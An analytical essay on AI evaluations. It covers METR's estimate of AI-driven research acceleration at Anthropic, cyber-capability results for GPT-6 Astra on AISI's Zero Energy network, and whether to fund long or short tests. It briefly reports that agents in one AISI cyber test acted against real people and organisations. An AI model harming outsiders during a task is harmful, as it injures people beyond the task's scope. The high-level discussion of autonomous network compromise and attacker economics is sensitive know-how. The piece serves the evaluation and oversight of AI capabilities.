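From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They reviewed scores for unreleased models, measures of training and computing power, and records of how staff used AI, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

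The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It estimates, with much uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR warns that the index may overstate the acceleration because it covers work that is easy to verify. If gains on this work have always carried over to other work at the same reduced rate, the ratio of the new rate of progress to the old one is still right. The ratio is wrong only if recent gains carry over less well than earlier ones did. If all the gains before October 2025 carried over but only two thirds of those since did, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. That is possible, because companies train heavily on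 work that a program can score, but nobody outside Anthropic has the data to check it.

METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Saturation could cause this error. 80,000 Hours reports an example from METR: AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster, even though AI is now solving famous open problems.

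Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success, objects that one of the recent models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he gets about 1.4 times the earlier rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can therefore check mainly the part based on easily scored tasks.

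Such estimates can be too imprecise to show whether a company has crossed a fixed threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours. An interval as wide as the one for the October estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.0. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. In a later filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had crossed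 its threshold, citing the current pace and what it expected of its next models.

### A simulated company network

Short tests of hacking have saturated too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model had scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on short tests of individual skills, which Irregular calls atomic challenges. AISI ran both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that takes many dependent steps to compromise.

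| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| AISI: Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The two models performed similarly on the short challenges, but on the long task one always failed and the other always succeeded. Accumulated errors could account for some of this, since a model that passes 94% of independent challenges would get through 50 in a row only 4.5% of the time. But the long task also required the models to find their own route through the network, which the short challenges may not have done. In earlier simulations, AISI staff had planted a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route. The models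 were given only the objective, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier simulation.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's 12th run. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes put its true success rate above about 74% at 95% confidence. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for that model.

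Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than an attack on a real company. AISI ran automated protection software but had no people watching for intruders or responding to them. It had turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users. A setup error also let the models start further inside than AISI intended, though still without any login details. They therefore skipped part of the work of getting in, so the runs were not complete attacks.

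Other conditions made the test harder. AISI gave the models no internet access or human help, and it thinks a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results. It therefore presents the result as a minimum. That is right for this network, but the models could do worse against a company with a competent security team. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, which suits a test of underlying ability but makes the result weak evidence of what a member of the public could get the model to do.

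The lack of defenders in Zero Energy probably matters most, because evading detection is the only skill in the table on which GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor. METR's *Progress Report* likewise found agents much weaker on challenges that required stealth, strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent's actions. Without defenders, the evaluation left out much of what the models still do badly.

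Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, makes a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

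A low success rate would offer little protection here, because attempts are cheap. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. If defenders cut the model's success rate to one in 20, an attacker could still try 60 similar companies for about $10,000. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

The same favourable conditions make the older model's failure more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on a network with no human defenders, and presumably with the same accidental head start, so it would be surprising if the model could break into a better-defended network of the same kind. The model might still have succeeded with a different harness or budget from AISI's.

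### Fewer long tests or many short ones

Evaluators with limited money and staff have to decide how much to spend on tests like Zero Energy. The table above supports running fewer, longer and more realistic tests, since the short challenges showed almost no sign of a change from no successes to all successes. Running such tests is not the main expense, as a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price come to about $2,000. METR goes further and considers periodic assessments of a whole company, including its unreleased models and how it uses them, much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. For its first such report, METR added eight open-ended challenge tasks to its benchmarks.

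Most of the work is in building the test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Realism can also be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had given them internet access because an attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and could resume most of its work only around the start of October.

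Cheap tests that evaluators can run on every new model have a different advantage, which is that they can show progress while a model still fails every long task. If steps are independent, success on a task of 100 steps depends on step accuracy like this:

| Step accuracy | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

When step accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, scores on a short test improve, while attempts at a long task still fail. When it rises from 99% to 99.9%, the short test score barely changes, while success on the long task rises from 37% to 90%. The short test therefore gives an earlier warning, but it saturates at about the time the long task becomes feasible.

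AISI's record fits this pattern. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's estimates of how fast the time horizon for hacking was growing, which come from short, narrow tasks with a capped token budget. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. Anyone following these estimates had several months' notice that cyber ability was accelerating, but the estimates did not show how far it would get, and AISI wrongly expected Zero Energy to last.

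Governments also use such comparisons to plan. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by four to six months. From this, Haigh infers that abilities like Astra's will probably reach open models during 2027. But AISI cautioned earlier in the year that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps. A lag estimated from one set of tests may not hold for an ability that appears only on long tasks.

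Short tests seem the better use of money when models still fail many of them, or when evaluators are tracking models that trail the leaders. For the leading models in cyber attack and AI research, most short tests have little left to measure, so the argument for longer ones is much stronger. Evaluators have to start building long tests early because each one takes five months. If they wait until the short tests saturate, they will probably finish the long test after the model they built it for has been released.
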